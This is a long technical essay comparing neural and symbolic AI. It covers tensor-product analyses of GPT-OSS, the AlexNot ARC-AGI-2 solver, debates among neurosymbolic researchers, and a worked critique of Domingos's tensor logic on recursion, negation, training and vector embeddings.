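A neural model that writes good programs may already represent symbols internally. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing a network's internal vectors with the output of an explicitly symbolic equation and checking whether the network still worked.

The equation has to solve what cognitive scientists call the binding problem. If a network represented a flight by adding the vectors for its two cities, a flight from B to D would look the same as one from D to B. McCoy and colleagues use the tensor products that Paul Smolensky, one of the four authors, proposed in 1990 and that Domingos also cites. Each structure consists of fillers, such as cities, and roles, such as origin and destination. The method multiplies each filler's vector by its role's vector, using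 the outer product, and adds up the results:

```
B = (2, 1)    D = (0, 3)    origin = (1, 0)    destination = (0, 1)

B to D:   B ⊗ origin + D ⊗ destination  =  rows (2, 0) and (1, 3)
D to B:   D ⊗ origin + B ⊗ destination  =  rows (0, 2) and (3, 1)
```

The two flights now have different representations, and the first column always contains the origin. The full equation is

```
E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b
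```

where f stands for the fillers, r for the roles, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result into the form that the network uses. These operations can hide the columns from a human reader without destroying the structure.

The researchers first decide which fillers and roles to look for. They then fit the vectors, W, and b so that the equation's output matches the network's own vectors as closely as possible. Finally, they feed that output to the rest of the network and count how often the network still gives the right answer.

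The first experiments used small networks that manipulate lists of up to six letters. For ten networks that reverse a list, an equation that gave each letter's position from both ends preserved at least 99.98% of the correct answers. An equation that counted positions only from the left did badly, which suggests that the method isn't flexible enough to imitate anything. The result also held for other tasks and architectures, including transformers.

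The main experiment used GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in four domains:

- **Arithmetic:** expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3.
- **Logic:** syllogisms, with four possible conclusions to choose from.
- **Code:** the output of short Python functions on lists.
- **Language:** turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question.

McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's vectors for the variable part of the input in all 25 layers, but kept the original vectors for the fixed instructions. Accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the unmodified model's on every task, with the largest difference in arithmetic.

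This doesn't show that the model uses the parts of the structure separately, so they also edited individual parts. For the expression −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14, they subtracted the equation's vector for "3 in this position" and added the one for "8 in this position". If the model uses the structure, it should now answer −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. They also changed the role of "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and the model then behaved as if the economists were polite instead of the tourists. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

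The equation could in principle store an unrelated vector for each pair, such as "B as origin". To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation without some of the pairs and then tested it on those pairs. On every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic, the equation did substantially better than would be possible if the model had stored each pair separately.

Other work studies computation rather than representation. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang et al. found a three-stage process in language models. Early layers turn words into abstract variables, middle layers continue the pattern of variables, and later layers look up the word the next variable stands for. *Why Neural Networks Can Discover Symbolic Structure* offers a theory of how training could produce such structure, using homomorphisms and commutative semirings, which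 are also used in database theory.

I find the evidence for symbolic representations strong, but representing symbols doesn't guarantee correct inference. The equation describes which symbols are present and their positions, and the model still has to infer the conclusion from them. GPT-OSS gets only 76% of the syllogisms right, even though its vectors fit the symbolic description well. A theorem prover given the same premises would get all of them right.

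The structure is also approximate. A correct edit to a Datalog fact always produces its logical consequences, while about one in ten edits to GPT-OSS failed. McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, the view that neural networks approach symbol systems without quite becoming them. They also acknowledge that networks often fail on new combinations of familiar parts. In an earlier study they describe, a network that had met "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when the word was an object.

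The study supports only a limited case for separation. Engineers may not need to build symbolic representations into a network, but they still need an external checker if they want guarantees. The study also gives Domingos some support, because the equation is an einsum plus a constant. The same algebra describes both a symbolic structure and the vectors of a working language model, although nobody wrote that model in a neurosymbolic language.

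### Symbolic search against current models

The opposite experiment is to leave out neural networks. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) does this with AlexNot, a purely symbolic solver for the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, so a programmer can't supply the rules in advance. AlexNot runs an evolutionary search for short programs that reproduce the examples. Pattern-matchers for basic ideas such as movement and counting guide the search.

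AlexNot scored 13.33% on the 120 public evaluation puzzles, which is equivalent to solving 16 of them. It used 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle, so the whole set cost less than half a cent. The comparison with other systems involves three different test sets:

| System | Approach | ARC-AGI-2 test set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | symbolic | public | 13.33% |
| NVARC, 2025 winner | neural | private | 24.03% |
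| AlexNot with NVARC | ensemble | Kaggle leaderboard | 31.53% |
| Fields Model, 2026 winner | competition entry | private | 91.25% |

Case and Danger call AlexNot's score "on par" with the top three of 2025. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), those teams scored 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%, so AlexNot would have come third. But the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that anyone writing pattern-matchers can study the public puzzles, while outsiders never see the private ones. Every puzzle in each evaluation set was solved by at least two people, so the sets should be roughly comparable in difficulty, but having seen the public puzzles could still be an advantage.

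The ensemble's score is more encouraging because it comes from hidden puzzles. It suggests that AlexNot can solve some puzzles that NVARC misses. Subtracting NVARC's 24.03 from the ensemble's 31.53 doesn't give the size of the gain, because NVARC's score comes from the private set and the ensemble's comes from the live Kaggle leaderboard, which uses the semi-private set.

Within a year, neither score was competitive. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private set in December 2026 with open-source programs that run offline. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November. A purely symbolic solver is therefore far less accurate than the best systems. But Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning as well as to test-time adaptation, which means adjusting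 a system to each new problem, so the competition results don't clearly favor neural networks either.

AlexNot's main advantage is its low price. NVARC cost about $0.20 per puzzle, which would pay for AlexNot to attempt more than 5,000. A symbolic solver this cheap is worth running alongside a neural one, even if it solves only a few extra puzzles. Case and Danger argue for hybrids rather than a return to purely symbolic AI. Their own hybrid combines two complete systems very loosely, as an ensemble.

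### The replies from neurosymbolic researchers

d'Avila Garcez argues that a loose connection gives up most of the benefits. He wants knowledge to move back and forth in a "neurosymbolic cycle". Engineers extract symbolic rules from a partly trained network, reason formally about them, put the consolidated knowledge back into a smaller network, and continue training.

He argues that reusing a learned rule in many places can reduce the need for data. Suppose a network learns from pictures which of two towers is taller. If engineers can extract the rule that "greater than" is transitive, they can reuse it for a network that compares handwritten digits. The second network should then need fewer examples, and the rule holds for towers and numbers of any size. He argues that reuse should also save energy by allowing smaller networks, whereas the usual way of scaling up requires ever more parameters,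 data and electricity.

He adds that errors accumulate when a network reasons in many steps. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of 20 steps is right only about 36% of the time. A chain of symbolic rules doesn't lose accuracy this way, because applying a rule is exact.

The argument is plausible, but it depends on extracting the rules, which d'Avila Garcez himself calls the main bottleneck. He thinks extraction may be impossible for large language models, and proposes extracting knowledge from small parts of a network during training instead. The GPT-OSS study gives some reason for optimism because it produced a compact description that preserved the model's behaviour. But it took about 3,000 hours of GPU time for six narrow tasks, people had to choose the roles, and the description covers representations rather than rules. Even a successfully extracted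 rule may differ from the network, so exact reasoning from the rule may still reach conclusions that don't describe what the network does.

His claims about savings are mostly predictions about what the cycle should achieve. AlexNot is better evidence that symbolic methods can be efficient, though it doesn't use the cycle. An external tool already keeps errors from accumulating in any steps that the model passes to it.

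d'Avila Garcez also wrote in December 2025 that the attempt to reach general intelligence through scale alone had failed, and that the ability to adapt to novelty from a few examples was still missing. That judgement has aged badly. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests this ability in games, GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9% and usually needed fewer actions than the median human player. ARC Prize doesn't consider this proof of general intelligence, and it has no bearing on whether the model's reasoning is sound. But it does undercut the claim that current models can't cope with unfamiliar problems.

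Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for hybrid systems for decades. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he forecast that work on neurosymbolic AI and world models would escalate, and that general intelligence would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He also wrote that many people would agree that scaling had reached diminishing returns. By April he thought events were proving him right, and in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* he pointed to leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The code included a 3,167-line file, much of it if-then rules with 486 branch points, which he regards as classical symbolic AI. In May, Marcus (2026) called the industry's use of such tools "absolute vindication".

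Marcus claims that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. Testing this would require varying the model and the surrounding code separately. ARC Prize came close to running half of that test when it tried GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to its task. The best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other. This supports Marcus's view that the software around a model can matter a great deal. But the better harness worked by preserving the model's own reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations, rather than by adding logical rules.

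### Whether calling a tool counts

The prediction that neurosymbolic work would escalate is hard to score without an agreed definition of "neurosymbolic". Marcus counts any system in which conventional code does an important part of the work, including ChatGPT's Code Interpreter and AlphaProof. D'Avila Garcez is stricter. He writes that a network isn't neurosymbolic just because it is written in Python or because its inputs and outputs are symbols. He accepts that an agent becomes neurosymbolic when it generates a program and a computer executes it, but he would like the combination to have a formal semantics, because running code without one can have unintended consequences.

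Three possible definitions classify the systems differently:

| Requirement | Claude Code | GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% | AlphaProof | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional code controls the network | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A separate symbolic system does some of the reasoning | when it runs programs | no | yes | yes |
| Gradients pass through the symbolic reasoning | no | no | no | yes |

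Under the first definition, Marcus is right about nearly everything, but so many systems qualify that his prediction is no longer interesting. Even an ordinary image classifier would count if a few if-then rules controlled when it ran.

The second is closest to the usual meaning of neurosymbolic AI, and it supports Marcus more strongly. Models that write programs and proofs do rely on symbolic tools, as he said they would have to. But this also supports Stein and colleagues, who recommended this architecture as an alternative to joint training. GPT-6 Astra's best result on ARC-AGI-3 supports neither position, because ARC Prize describes running code only in the separate PRO-LONG setup. The model used a compact symbolic notation in its notes, but no outside system reasoned with it.

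Under the third definition, the advocates of separation have the stronger case. AlphaProof and Claude Code work without passing gradients through a logic, and DeepProbLog, which does pass them, has had no comparable success. Domingos wants one language for both parts as well as joint training, which is an even stronger requirement. These results don't refute him, because none of them compares tensor logic with a general model that uses a symbolic tool. To do better in such a comparison, tensor logic would need a task where gradients through the logic help more than a ready-made reasoner and a pretrained model.

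## Whether changing the data type changes recursion, negation and learning

To train a program through its logical rules, a programmer has to run those rules on real numbers. Changing the data type affects whether a recursive program stops, what "not" means and whether there is a gradient to follow, because each data type has its own addition and multiplication. Domingos treats the change as small, since he considers neural and symbolic AI "fundamentally equivalent, differing only in the atomic data types used". That is nearly right for a single rule, such as the one for two-leg trips.

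### One extra flight

Suppose an airline adds a flight from D back to A, while the two Reach rules stay the same. With true/false values, the first round derives five facts, the second brings the total to ten and the third to sixteen. Every city can now reach every city, including itself, so the fourth round adds nothing.

With ordinary addition and multiplication, and a value of 1 for each flight, the entry for (A, D) counts routes. There are two routes with two legs. A traveller can also continue from D to A and repeat the trip, choosing between two stopovers each time, so there are four routes with five legs, eight with eight legs, and so on. If each flight has the value 0.5 instead, each lap doubles the number of routes but multiplies the value of each one by 0.125, so each new batch is worth a quarter of the previous one.

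| Rounds | True/false | Number of routes | Total at 0.5 per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | true | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | true | 6 | 0.625 |
| 8 | true | 14 | 0.65625 |
| 11 | true | 30 | 0.6640625 |

The number of routes grows without limit. The last column approaches 2/3 but never reaches it. With standard 64-bit numbers, the total would stop changing after about 80 rounds, but only because the next increase is too small to store.

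The result also depends on the weights. At 0.75 per flight, the total approaches 7.2. Above about 0.79, each batch adds more than the previous one and the total grows without limit. The rules and the flights are the same in all these cases, so raising the weights during training could turn a program that has an answer into one that doesn't.

A programmer could skip the rounds and solve for the total directly, as Sato's matrix method does. With a weight of 0.5 per flight, the equation is x = 0.5 + 0.25x, and the solution is exactly 2/3. For the number of routes, the equation is x = 2 + 2x. Its only solution is −2, which cannot be a number of routes, so Sato's method needs small weights.

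Domingos doesn't specify a stopping criterion for such programs, or explain what the values mean if the process is stopped early. The anonymous review for Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence objects that tensor logic uses recursive equations over real numbers "without addressing the semantic issues". This is a fair criticism of programs with loops, but the review's two examples, recurrent networks and message passing, are poor. In both, the steps are numbered and each depends only on the one before it, so no value depends on itself and the computation ends with the last step. Loopy belief propagation is a better example, because its messages travel round loops and may never converge.

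Shah and Zadrozny found that tensor operations and Datalog gave identical results on their genealogy, and they repeat the claim that the two differ only in their data types. A genealogy is an easy test of that claim because nobody is their own ancestor, so there are no loops and the recursion would have stopped even if the program had counted lines of descent.

### When recursion is guaranteed to stop

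Abo Khamis and colleagues found the exact condition under which every recursive program stops. It depends on how the semiring handles a single equation:

```
x = 1 + c · x
```

Starting from 0, the rounds give 1, then 1 + c, then 1 + c + c², and so on. We can think of c as the value of one lap of a loop. In the flight network, it is 2 when we count routes and 0.25 when each flight is worth 0.5. An element c is p-stable if the sum no longer changes after the term cᵖ:

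```
1 + c + c² + … + cᵖ  =  1 + c + c² + … + cᵖ + cᵖ⁺¹
```

A semiring is stable if each of its elements is p-stable for some p. True/false values are 0-stable because "true or anything" is true. Cheapest fares are 0-stable because the semiring's 1 is a fare of zero, and the minimum of zero and any fare is zero. An extra lap therefore never makes a trip cheaper. The semiring that keeps the two lowest fares is 1-stable. Counting isn't stable because the sums 1, 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on keep growing.

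Negative fares break stability. If the flight from D to A came with a rebate of 10, the lap through B would cost 3 + 4 − 10 = −3. Every further lap would reduce the fare by another 3, so the program would never find the cheapest trip.

For semirings with a suitable order on their values, the theorem has three parts:

- Every recursive program stops on every input if and only if the semiring is stable.
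- There is a limit on the number of rounds that depends only on how many objects the data contain, and not on the values, if and only if one p works for every element.
- If p is 0, a program stops within N rounds, where N is the number of facts it could possibly derive.

For four cities N is 16, and the true/false program needed only three rounds.

An equation with one unknown settles the matter for every program. The reason is easier to see for linear programs, such as Reach, in which each rule has at most one recursive condition. *On the Convergence Rate of Linear Datalog° over Stable Semirings* (Im, Moseley and colleagues, 2023) breaks any very long route into a simple path plus some loops. If the route is long enough, it must repeat one of those loops more than p times. Stability means that shorter routes already account for its contribution, so adding it changes nothing. A linear program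 with n derivable facts therefore stops within a number of rounds proportional to p·n³, whereas the earlier bound grew exponentially with n. Im and colleagues first claimed that some programs need that many rounds, but they withdrew the claim after learning of an error, so the true worst case is still unknown.

The theorem is about whether every program stops on every input, so a particular program can stop even if the semiring is unstable. In the original network, which has no loop, the number of routes from A to D settles at 2. The theorem also assumes that programs use only sums and products, so it doesn't cover sigmoids. A sigmoid inside a loop keeps the values between 0 and 1, but they may never settle. With x = sig(5 − 10x), for example, the value ends up alternating between about 0.99 and 0.01 from one round to the next.

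Domingos has a good reply for logical programs, because his translation of a Datalog rule includes a step function:

```
Reach[x, z] = step(Flight[x, z] + Flight[x, y] Reach[y, z])
```

This equation turns every count back into 0 or 1 in each round, and it stops after three rounds, as Datalog does. Tensor logic therefore keeps Datalog's guarantee of termination for Datalog programs, but loses it when a programmer removes the step function.

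### Where to put the step function

A program without recursion can apply the step function once, to the final result, if no number is negative. This is safe because the step function is then a homomorphism, which means that it obeys two laws:

```
step(a + b) = step(a) or step(b)
step(a · b) = step(a) and step(b)
```

Fan, Koutris and Roy (2025), in *Circuits and Formulas for Datalog over Semirings*, call a semiring positive if mapping 0 to false and every other element to true turns addition into "or" and multiplication into "and".

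The laws also cover recursion. After any number of rounds, the positive entries are exactly the facts the true/false program has derived in the same number of rounds. Someone who only wants to know which cities are connected could run the looped network at 0.5 per flight for sixteen rounds, apply the step function, and get the right answer even though the weights were still changing.

Negative numbers break both laws. The sum of 1 and −1 is 0, which the step function maps to false, although "step(1) or step(−1)" is true. The product of −1 and −1 is 1, so two false conditions produce a true conclusion. Suppose training has produced these strengths for the original flights:

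| Flight | Strength |
|---|---|
| A to B | 1 |
| B to D | 1 |
| A to C | −1 |
| C to D | 1 |

If the program applies the step function to the flights first, the route through B remains, so there is a trip from A to D. If it applies the function at the end, the total is 1·1 + (−1)·1 = 0, so there is no trip.

Neural networks use negative weights everywhere. If all the weights were zero or positive and every nonlinearity increased with its input, raising an input could never lower the output. A network like that couldn't learn that more fog means fewer departures, unless someone supplied the absence of fog as an input. Banning negative weights would restore the two laws but make the network much less useful.

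A defender of tensor logic can answer that programmers should put a step function in every logical equation and use negative weights only in the neural ones. Each logical equation then receives only 0s and 1s, and both laws hold. This works, but moving a step function can change what the program means, so a compiler can't move it freely.

Some programs need a threshold inside the loop. Abo Khamis and colleagues give the example of company control, where one company controls another if it and the companies it controls own more than half of the shares. Suppose X owns 60% of Y and 30% of Z, while Y owns 25% of Z. X controls Y, so all of Y's 25% counts towards X's share of Z. That gives X 55%, so X controls Z too. A program that multiplied the holdings and applied the threshold at the end would get 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45 and wrongly report that X doesn't control Z. The correct program still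 has a well-defined answer because extra shares never reduce control. But the convergence theorem doesn't cover it, since a threshold is neither a sum nor a product.

### Why the answer depends on an order

Datalog's answer is the least fixpoint, which is the smallest set of facts that satisfies the rules. A larger set can also satisfy them. Suppose the looped network had a fifth city, E, with no flights to it. The rules would still be satisfied if A, B, C and D could all reach E. A would reach it through B, B through D, and D through A. Each of these facts would support another, but none would rest on an actual flight to E. Forward chaining avoids such circular answers by starting with no facts and adding only what follows.

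"Least" requires an order. In the natural order of a semiring, x is below y if adding something to x can produce y. This puts false below true and puts the non-negative numbers in their usual order. With negative numbers, it is no longer an order, because adding −2 to 5 gives 3 and adding 2 to 3 gives 5, so 3 and 5 are each below the other.

The usual order of the real numbers doesn't solve the problem, because there is no smallest real number to start from and multiplying by a negative number reverses the order. A higher value in one round can then produce a lower value in the next, so the values no longer rise towards an answer.

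Subtraction is also incompatible with stability, except in the trivial system where 0 and 1 are the same. In a stable semiring, adding more 1s eventually stops changing the total, so for some p the sum of p ones equals the sum of p + 1 ones. Subtracting p ones from each side would then give 0 = 1. This is the clearest objection to the word "only", because changing from true/false values to real numbers removes the property the guarantee depends on.

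One repair is to add an "undefined" value that is below every number. Abo Khamis and colleagues illustrate it with a program that adds up the cost of a part and all its components. Part d costs 10, and part c costs 1 and contains d, so the total for c is 11. Parts a and b contain each other, so their totals would grow forever if the program started from 0. If every total starts as undefined, the program stops after three rounds and leaves a and b undefined.

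This is safe but strict. In the looped flight network, every entry depends on itself, so all sixteen would stay undefined, including the one that approaches 2/3. Numerical programmers often accept a value that has nearly settled, and for many purposes 0.6667 is as good as 2/3. That is reasonable, but there is then no guarantee for every input, and the programmer has to establish one for particular weights.

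### Rules that contain "not"

Datalog in its basic form has no "not", and neither version of the paper, including Domingos's 2026 journal submission, explains how to add it to rules. Many ordinary questions need it, such as which cities a traveller can't reach:

```
Unreachable(x, y) ← City(x), City(y), not Reach(x, y)
```

In the original network of four cities, five pairs are reachable and eleven aren't. Adding the flight from D to A makes all sixteen reachable, so one new fact removes the eleven conclusions that a pair is not reachable. Without "not", a new fact can only add conclusions.

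The order of execution therefore matters. If a program applied this rule in the first round, before it had derived Reach(A, D), it would wrongly conclude that D is unreachable from A. The usual solution is stratified negation, in which the program finishes computing a relation before any rule uses its negation. A tensor logic programmer can do the same, since Domingos's forward chaining executes equations in turn, and can write "not" as a subtraction:

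```
Unreachable[x, y] = step(1 − Reach[x, y])
```

Subtracting Reach from 1 gives the correct result when its values are true or false. But if Reach holds the weighted total of about 0.67 for (A, D), the subtraction leaves 0.33, and the step function marks a reachable city as unreachable. The programmer has to convert the totals to 0s and 1s before subtracting.

Stratification doesn't work if a relation depends on its own negation. Abo Khamis and colleagues use a game of this kind, which we can play on the flight network. Two players take turns to move a traveller along one flight, and a player who can't move loses:

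```
Win(x) ← Flight(x, y), not Win(y)
```

In the original network, a player whose turn comes at D loses because no flight leaves D. A player at B or C wins by moving to D, and a player at A loses because both moves give the opponent a winning position. With the flight from D to A, a player can always move, so the game never ends. The rule now makes A a win exactly when B or C is a loss, B and C wins exactly when D is a loss, and D a win exactly when A is a loss. A is therefore a win exactly when it is a loss, so no assignment of true and false satisfies the rule. A program that starts with every position false and recalculates all four in each round makes them all true, then all false, and so on forever.

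This failure occurs without real numbers. Database researchers have three main responses to it:

- **Stratified Datalog** doesn't allow such a rule. It is the most common choice in practice.
- **Stable models** are complete true/false assignments that the rules support without circular reasoning. The looped game has none.
- **The well-founded semantics** lets some facts remain undefined, which here correctly describes a game that nobody wins.

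Abo Khamis and colleagues show that a related three-valued logic fits into their framework if its values are ordered by information instead of truth. "Undefined" is below both true and false, neither of which is below the other. "Not" preserves this order, because finding out more about its input never changes an output that was already known. In the original game, the program settles D in the first round, B and C in the second, and A in the third. But this method doesn't always agree with Datalog. For the circular rule P ← P, Datalog makes P false, while this method leaves it undefined.

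Real numbers give x = 1 − x a solution, 0.5, but a program that starts from 0 will alternate between 0 and 1 and never reach it. The value would also be ambiguous, since 0.5 could mean either an undefined result or a connection of medium strength. A defender can fairly say that tensor logic can run stratified programs, which cover most practical needs. The remaining programs need a definition of "not" that Domingos hasn't given.

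### Replacing the step function for training

Gradient descent can't train a rule through the step function, because its slope is zero. Lowering the total for a wrong trip from 0.55 to 0.50, for example, would leave the output at 1. As a smooth replacement, Domingos uses a sigmoid with an adjustable temperature T:

```
σ(x, T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/T))
```

As T falls, the curve becomes steeper and looks more like a step. However, σ(0, T) is 0.5 at every temperature, while step(0) is 0. If a programmer simply replaced one function with the other, every pair of cities with no route between them would get the value 0.5. To avoid this, the programmer can subtract 0.5 from the total first:

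| T | No route (total 0) | One route (total 1) | Slope at either total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.066 |
| 0.01 | about 2 × 10⁻²² | almost exactly 1 | about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The table shows that a high temperature gives a useful slope but hardly any difference between true and false. The values become almost logical at a very low temperature, but the slope is then too small to learn from.

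Even the setting in the middle row can produce false conclusions. Suppose a hub has flights to 100 cities, none of which has a route to E. At T = 0.1, each city gets a value of 0.0067 for reaching E after the first round. In the second round, the program adds these values to get 0.67 for the hub, and the sigmoid turns that into 0.84. The program then treats the hub as connected to a city with no incoming flights. Datalog avoids this error because combining any number of false conditions still gives false.

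Domingos proposes thresholding the trained tensors to turn them back into logic. The result is an ordinary set of facts and rules, so its conclusions follow from them again. But training improved the smooth program, and the thresholded version may behave differently, as the decomposition of the flight matrix did.

The other answer is to avoid sending gradients through the logic. In the graph neural network described earlier, rules could derive which cities are neighbours, and training could adjust only the weights that process their features. The step function then doesn't interfere with training, because the gradient never has to pass through it. This keeps the rules exact, but training can't change them. A Datalog engine connected to PyTorch would give the same result.

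Loops cause a further difficulty for backpropagation through structure, which works through each example's derivations. In the looped network, Reach(A, D) has infinitely many derivations, one for each route. Fan and colleagues describe a case in which a finite number is enough. They call a derivation tight if no fact in it depends on itself, and Reach(A, D) has two of these, through B and through C. In a 0-stable semiring, the other derivations don't change the result. For example, an itinerary with an extra lap never beats the same itinerary without it. But over the real numbers, using only the tight derivations gives 0.5 instead of 2/3. Training on a finite set of derivations therefore trains a slightly different program from the one with the loop.

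### Programs that Datalog cannot express

Prolog has the function symbols that Datalog lacks. With them, a program can record the itinerary of each trip:

```
Trip(x, y, direct(x, y)) ← Flight(x, y)
Trip(x, z, via(x, r))    ← Flight(x, y), Trip(y, z, r)
```

The trip from A to D through B has the itinerary via(A, direct(B, D)). The looped network has infinitely many itineraries, so forward chaining never finishes, even with true/false values. A tensor would also need an index with infinitely many positions to store them.

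Prolog works with such terms by unification, which finds values for the variables that make two terms identical. To match via(A, r) with via(x, direct(B, D)), it sets x to A and r to direct(B, D). An einsum can check only whether two indices have the same value, so it can't match terms part by part. Since Domingos leaves unification to be implemented, his claim that all symbolic AI can use logic programming is broader than the part of logic programming he translates.

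The partial reply in Domingos's slides is that Prolog puts functions inside predicates while tensor logic puts them outside. The slides add that, by the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem, every function of several variables is a sum of functions of one variable. The theorem covers only continuous functions, and it needs sums inside other functions, as in xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2, because no function of x plus a function of y equals xy. The reply works for numerical functions, but an itinerary is a data structure, and adding numbers doesn't provide a way to build or match one.

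Domingos also argues that tensor logic is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation a general-purpose computer can, given enough time and memory. His proof is that one tensor equation can implement a recurrent neural network, which is Turing-complete according to a 1995 result by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag. According to the slides, Datalog isn't Turing-complete, so the two languages differ in more than their data type.

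The 1995 result depends on numbers with unlimited precision. With them, a network with a fixed number of units can store a sequence of any length in the digits of a single number, shifting the earlier digits along each time it adds a new one. A standard 64-bit number holds only about 16 decimal digits. A fixed network using such numbers has finitely many possible states, so it can't, for example, check whether the brackets balance in a text of any length.

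A Python program can use extra memory if someone installs it, but a fixed network can't unless its numbers also become longer. So although people call Python Turing-complete even though every real computer is finite, that doesn't justify saying the same of a fixed network. A better argument for Domingos's conclusion is that a tensor could represent the tape of a Turing machine, with one index for time and another for position, and equations could calculate the tape's contents at each step from the step before. All the values would be 0 or 1, so precision wouldn't matter.

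That argument needs indices such as t + 1 to continue without limit. The relation of consecutive numbers can replace such arithmetic, but only up to a maximum fixed in advance. This maximum gives a program that keeps its step functions Datalog's guarantee, but the language isn't Turing-complete. Removing the maximum makes it Turing-complete, but then no general method can determine whether a program will stop. Abo Khamis and colleagues give the same warning about a rule that ships each order on "date + 1", because it can keep creating new dates.

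### Which additions reduce to tensor equations

Domingos describes several other additions as notation. He is right about most of them, although some need a fixed size or extra equations:

| Addition | Does it reduce to tensor equations? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | yes | exponentials, row sums, reciprocals and products |
| Average | yes | the sum times the reciprocal of the count |
| Concatenation | yes, for fixed sizes | a relation that gives each value its new position |
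| Max-pooling | yes, for fixed sizes | repeated pairwise comparisons |
| External functions | not in general | the language calls other code |

Concatenation puts several vectors end to end, as a transformer does with the outputs of its attention heads. If there are two heads with three values each, the result has six values. A Boolean relation can specify where each one goes:

```
Merge[k] = Place(k, h, j) Attn[h, j]
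```

Counting from 0, Place(5, 1, 2) is true, so the last value of the second head goes to the last position. The equation is an ordinary einsum.

Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each block of an image. No single einsum followed by an elementwise function does this, but a programmer can compare two values at a time with relu, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

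```
max(a, b) = a + relu(b − a)
```

For 3 and 5, the formula gives 3 + 2 = 5, and for 5 and 3 it gives 5 + 0 = 5. A block of four values takes three comparisons. The formula uses subtraction, so it depends on the numbers that the convergence theorem excludes.

External functions can run any code, including code that never finishes or that gives different results for the same input. Calling outside code is normal in practical languages, including Prolog and Python. But the derivative rule and the guarantees for Datalog apply only to the equations, so a programmer who uses an external function has to supply its gradient and check its behaviour separately.

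## Whether reasoning with vectors stays logically sound

On Machine Learning Street Talk, Domingos said that the most important idea in his paper is "sound and transparent reasoning in embedding space", in which a program draws conclusions by multiplying the embeddings of objects instead of looking up facts. He claimed only soundness in the technical sense, which doesn't require the premises to be true. If the claim holds, a system could generalise from similar cases, as neural networks do, and also have a mode in which it derives only what its facts and rules imply.

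### Storing a set in one vector

Domingos represents each object as a random vector of length 1. The dot product of such a vector with itself is 1, and the dot product of two different ones is close to 0 if they have many dimensions. To store a set, a program adds up its members' vectors. To test whether an object belongs to the set, it takes the dot product of the object's vector with the sum and checks whether the result is above ½.

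Four dimensions are too few, which makes them useful for seeing what can go wrong:

```
A = (½, ½, ½, −½)      B = (½, ½, ½, ½)
C = (½, −½, ½, −½)     D = (½, ½, −½, −½)

B + C = (1, 0, 1, 0)
```

The sum of the vectors for B and C represents the cities with a direct flight from A. Its dot product is correctly 1 with B, 1 with C and 0 with D. But its dot product with A is also 1, because A has a dot product of ½ with each of B and C. The test therefore wrongly accepts a flight from A to itself.

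Domingos compares the method to a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that sometimes accepts an object that isn't in a set but never misses one that is. The sum of vectors can also miss members, because overlaps between vectors can be negative and pull a member's score below ½. Only false members violate soundness directly, but a missing member can still lead to a false conclusion if a later rule contains "not".

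### How often the test fails

The dot product of two random unit vectors with m dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√m. In a set of N members these overlaps add up to noise of about √(N/m), so non-members score about 0 and members about 1, give or take that amount. For a set of 100 members, with 14,541 objects to test, the normal distribution gives:

| Dimensions | Noise | Chance that one test fails | Expected errors in 14,541 tests |
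|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.625 | 21% | 3,081 |
| 2,500 | 0.2 | 0.6% | 90 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3 in 10 million | 0.004 |
| 20,000 | 0.07 | less than 1 in a trillion | 0.00000001 |

With 256 dimensions, the program would accept about 3,060 objects that don't belong to the set and only 79 of the 100 that do, so more than 97% of the objects it accepted would be wrong. With 10,000 dimensions, there is only a 0.4% chance that it misclassifies any of the 14,541 objects.

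The error rate falls very quickly as dimensions increase, which is the best argument for the method. But the last row has more dimensions than there are objects, so a programmer could give every object its own dimension. The vectors would then be exactly perpendicular, and there would be no errors. Random vectors make more sense for small sets drawn from a very large number of objects. For a million objects and sets of ten, 2,560 dimensions put the threshold eight standard deviations away. Testing every object against a million such sets would then produce fewer than 0.001 errors on average.

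### Embedding relations and rules

To embed a relation, Domingos takes the outer product of the two vectors in each fact and adds up the results, following Smolensky's 1990 method. A second equation retrieves the score for a particular pair:

```
EmbFlight[i, j] = Flight(x, y) Emb[x, i] Emb[y, j]
Score = EmbFlight[i, j] Emb[A, i] Emb[D, j]
```

Each stored flight adds the similarity of its origin to A times the similarity of its destination to D. There is no direct flight from A to D, but all four flights share one city with the question, so the score is

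```
B·D + C·D + A·B + A·C
```

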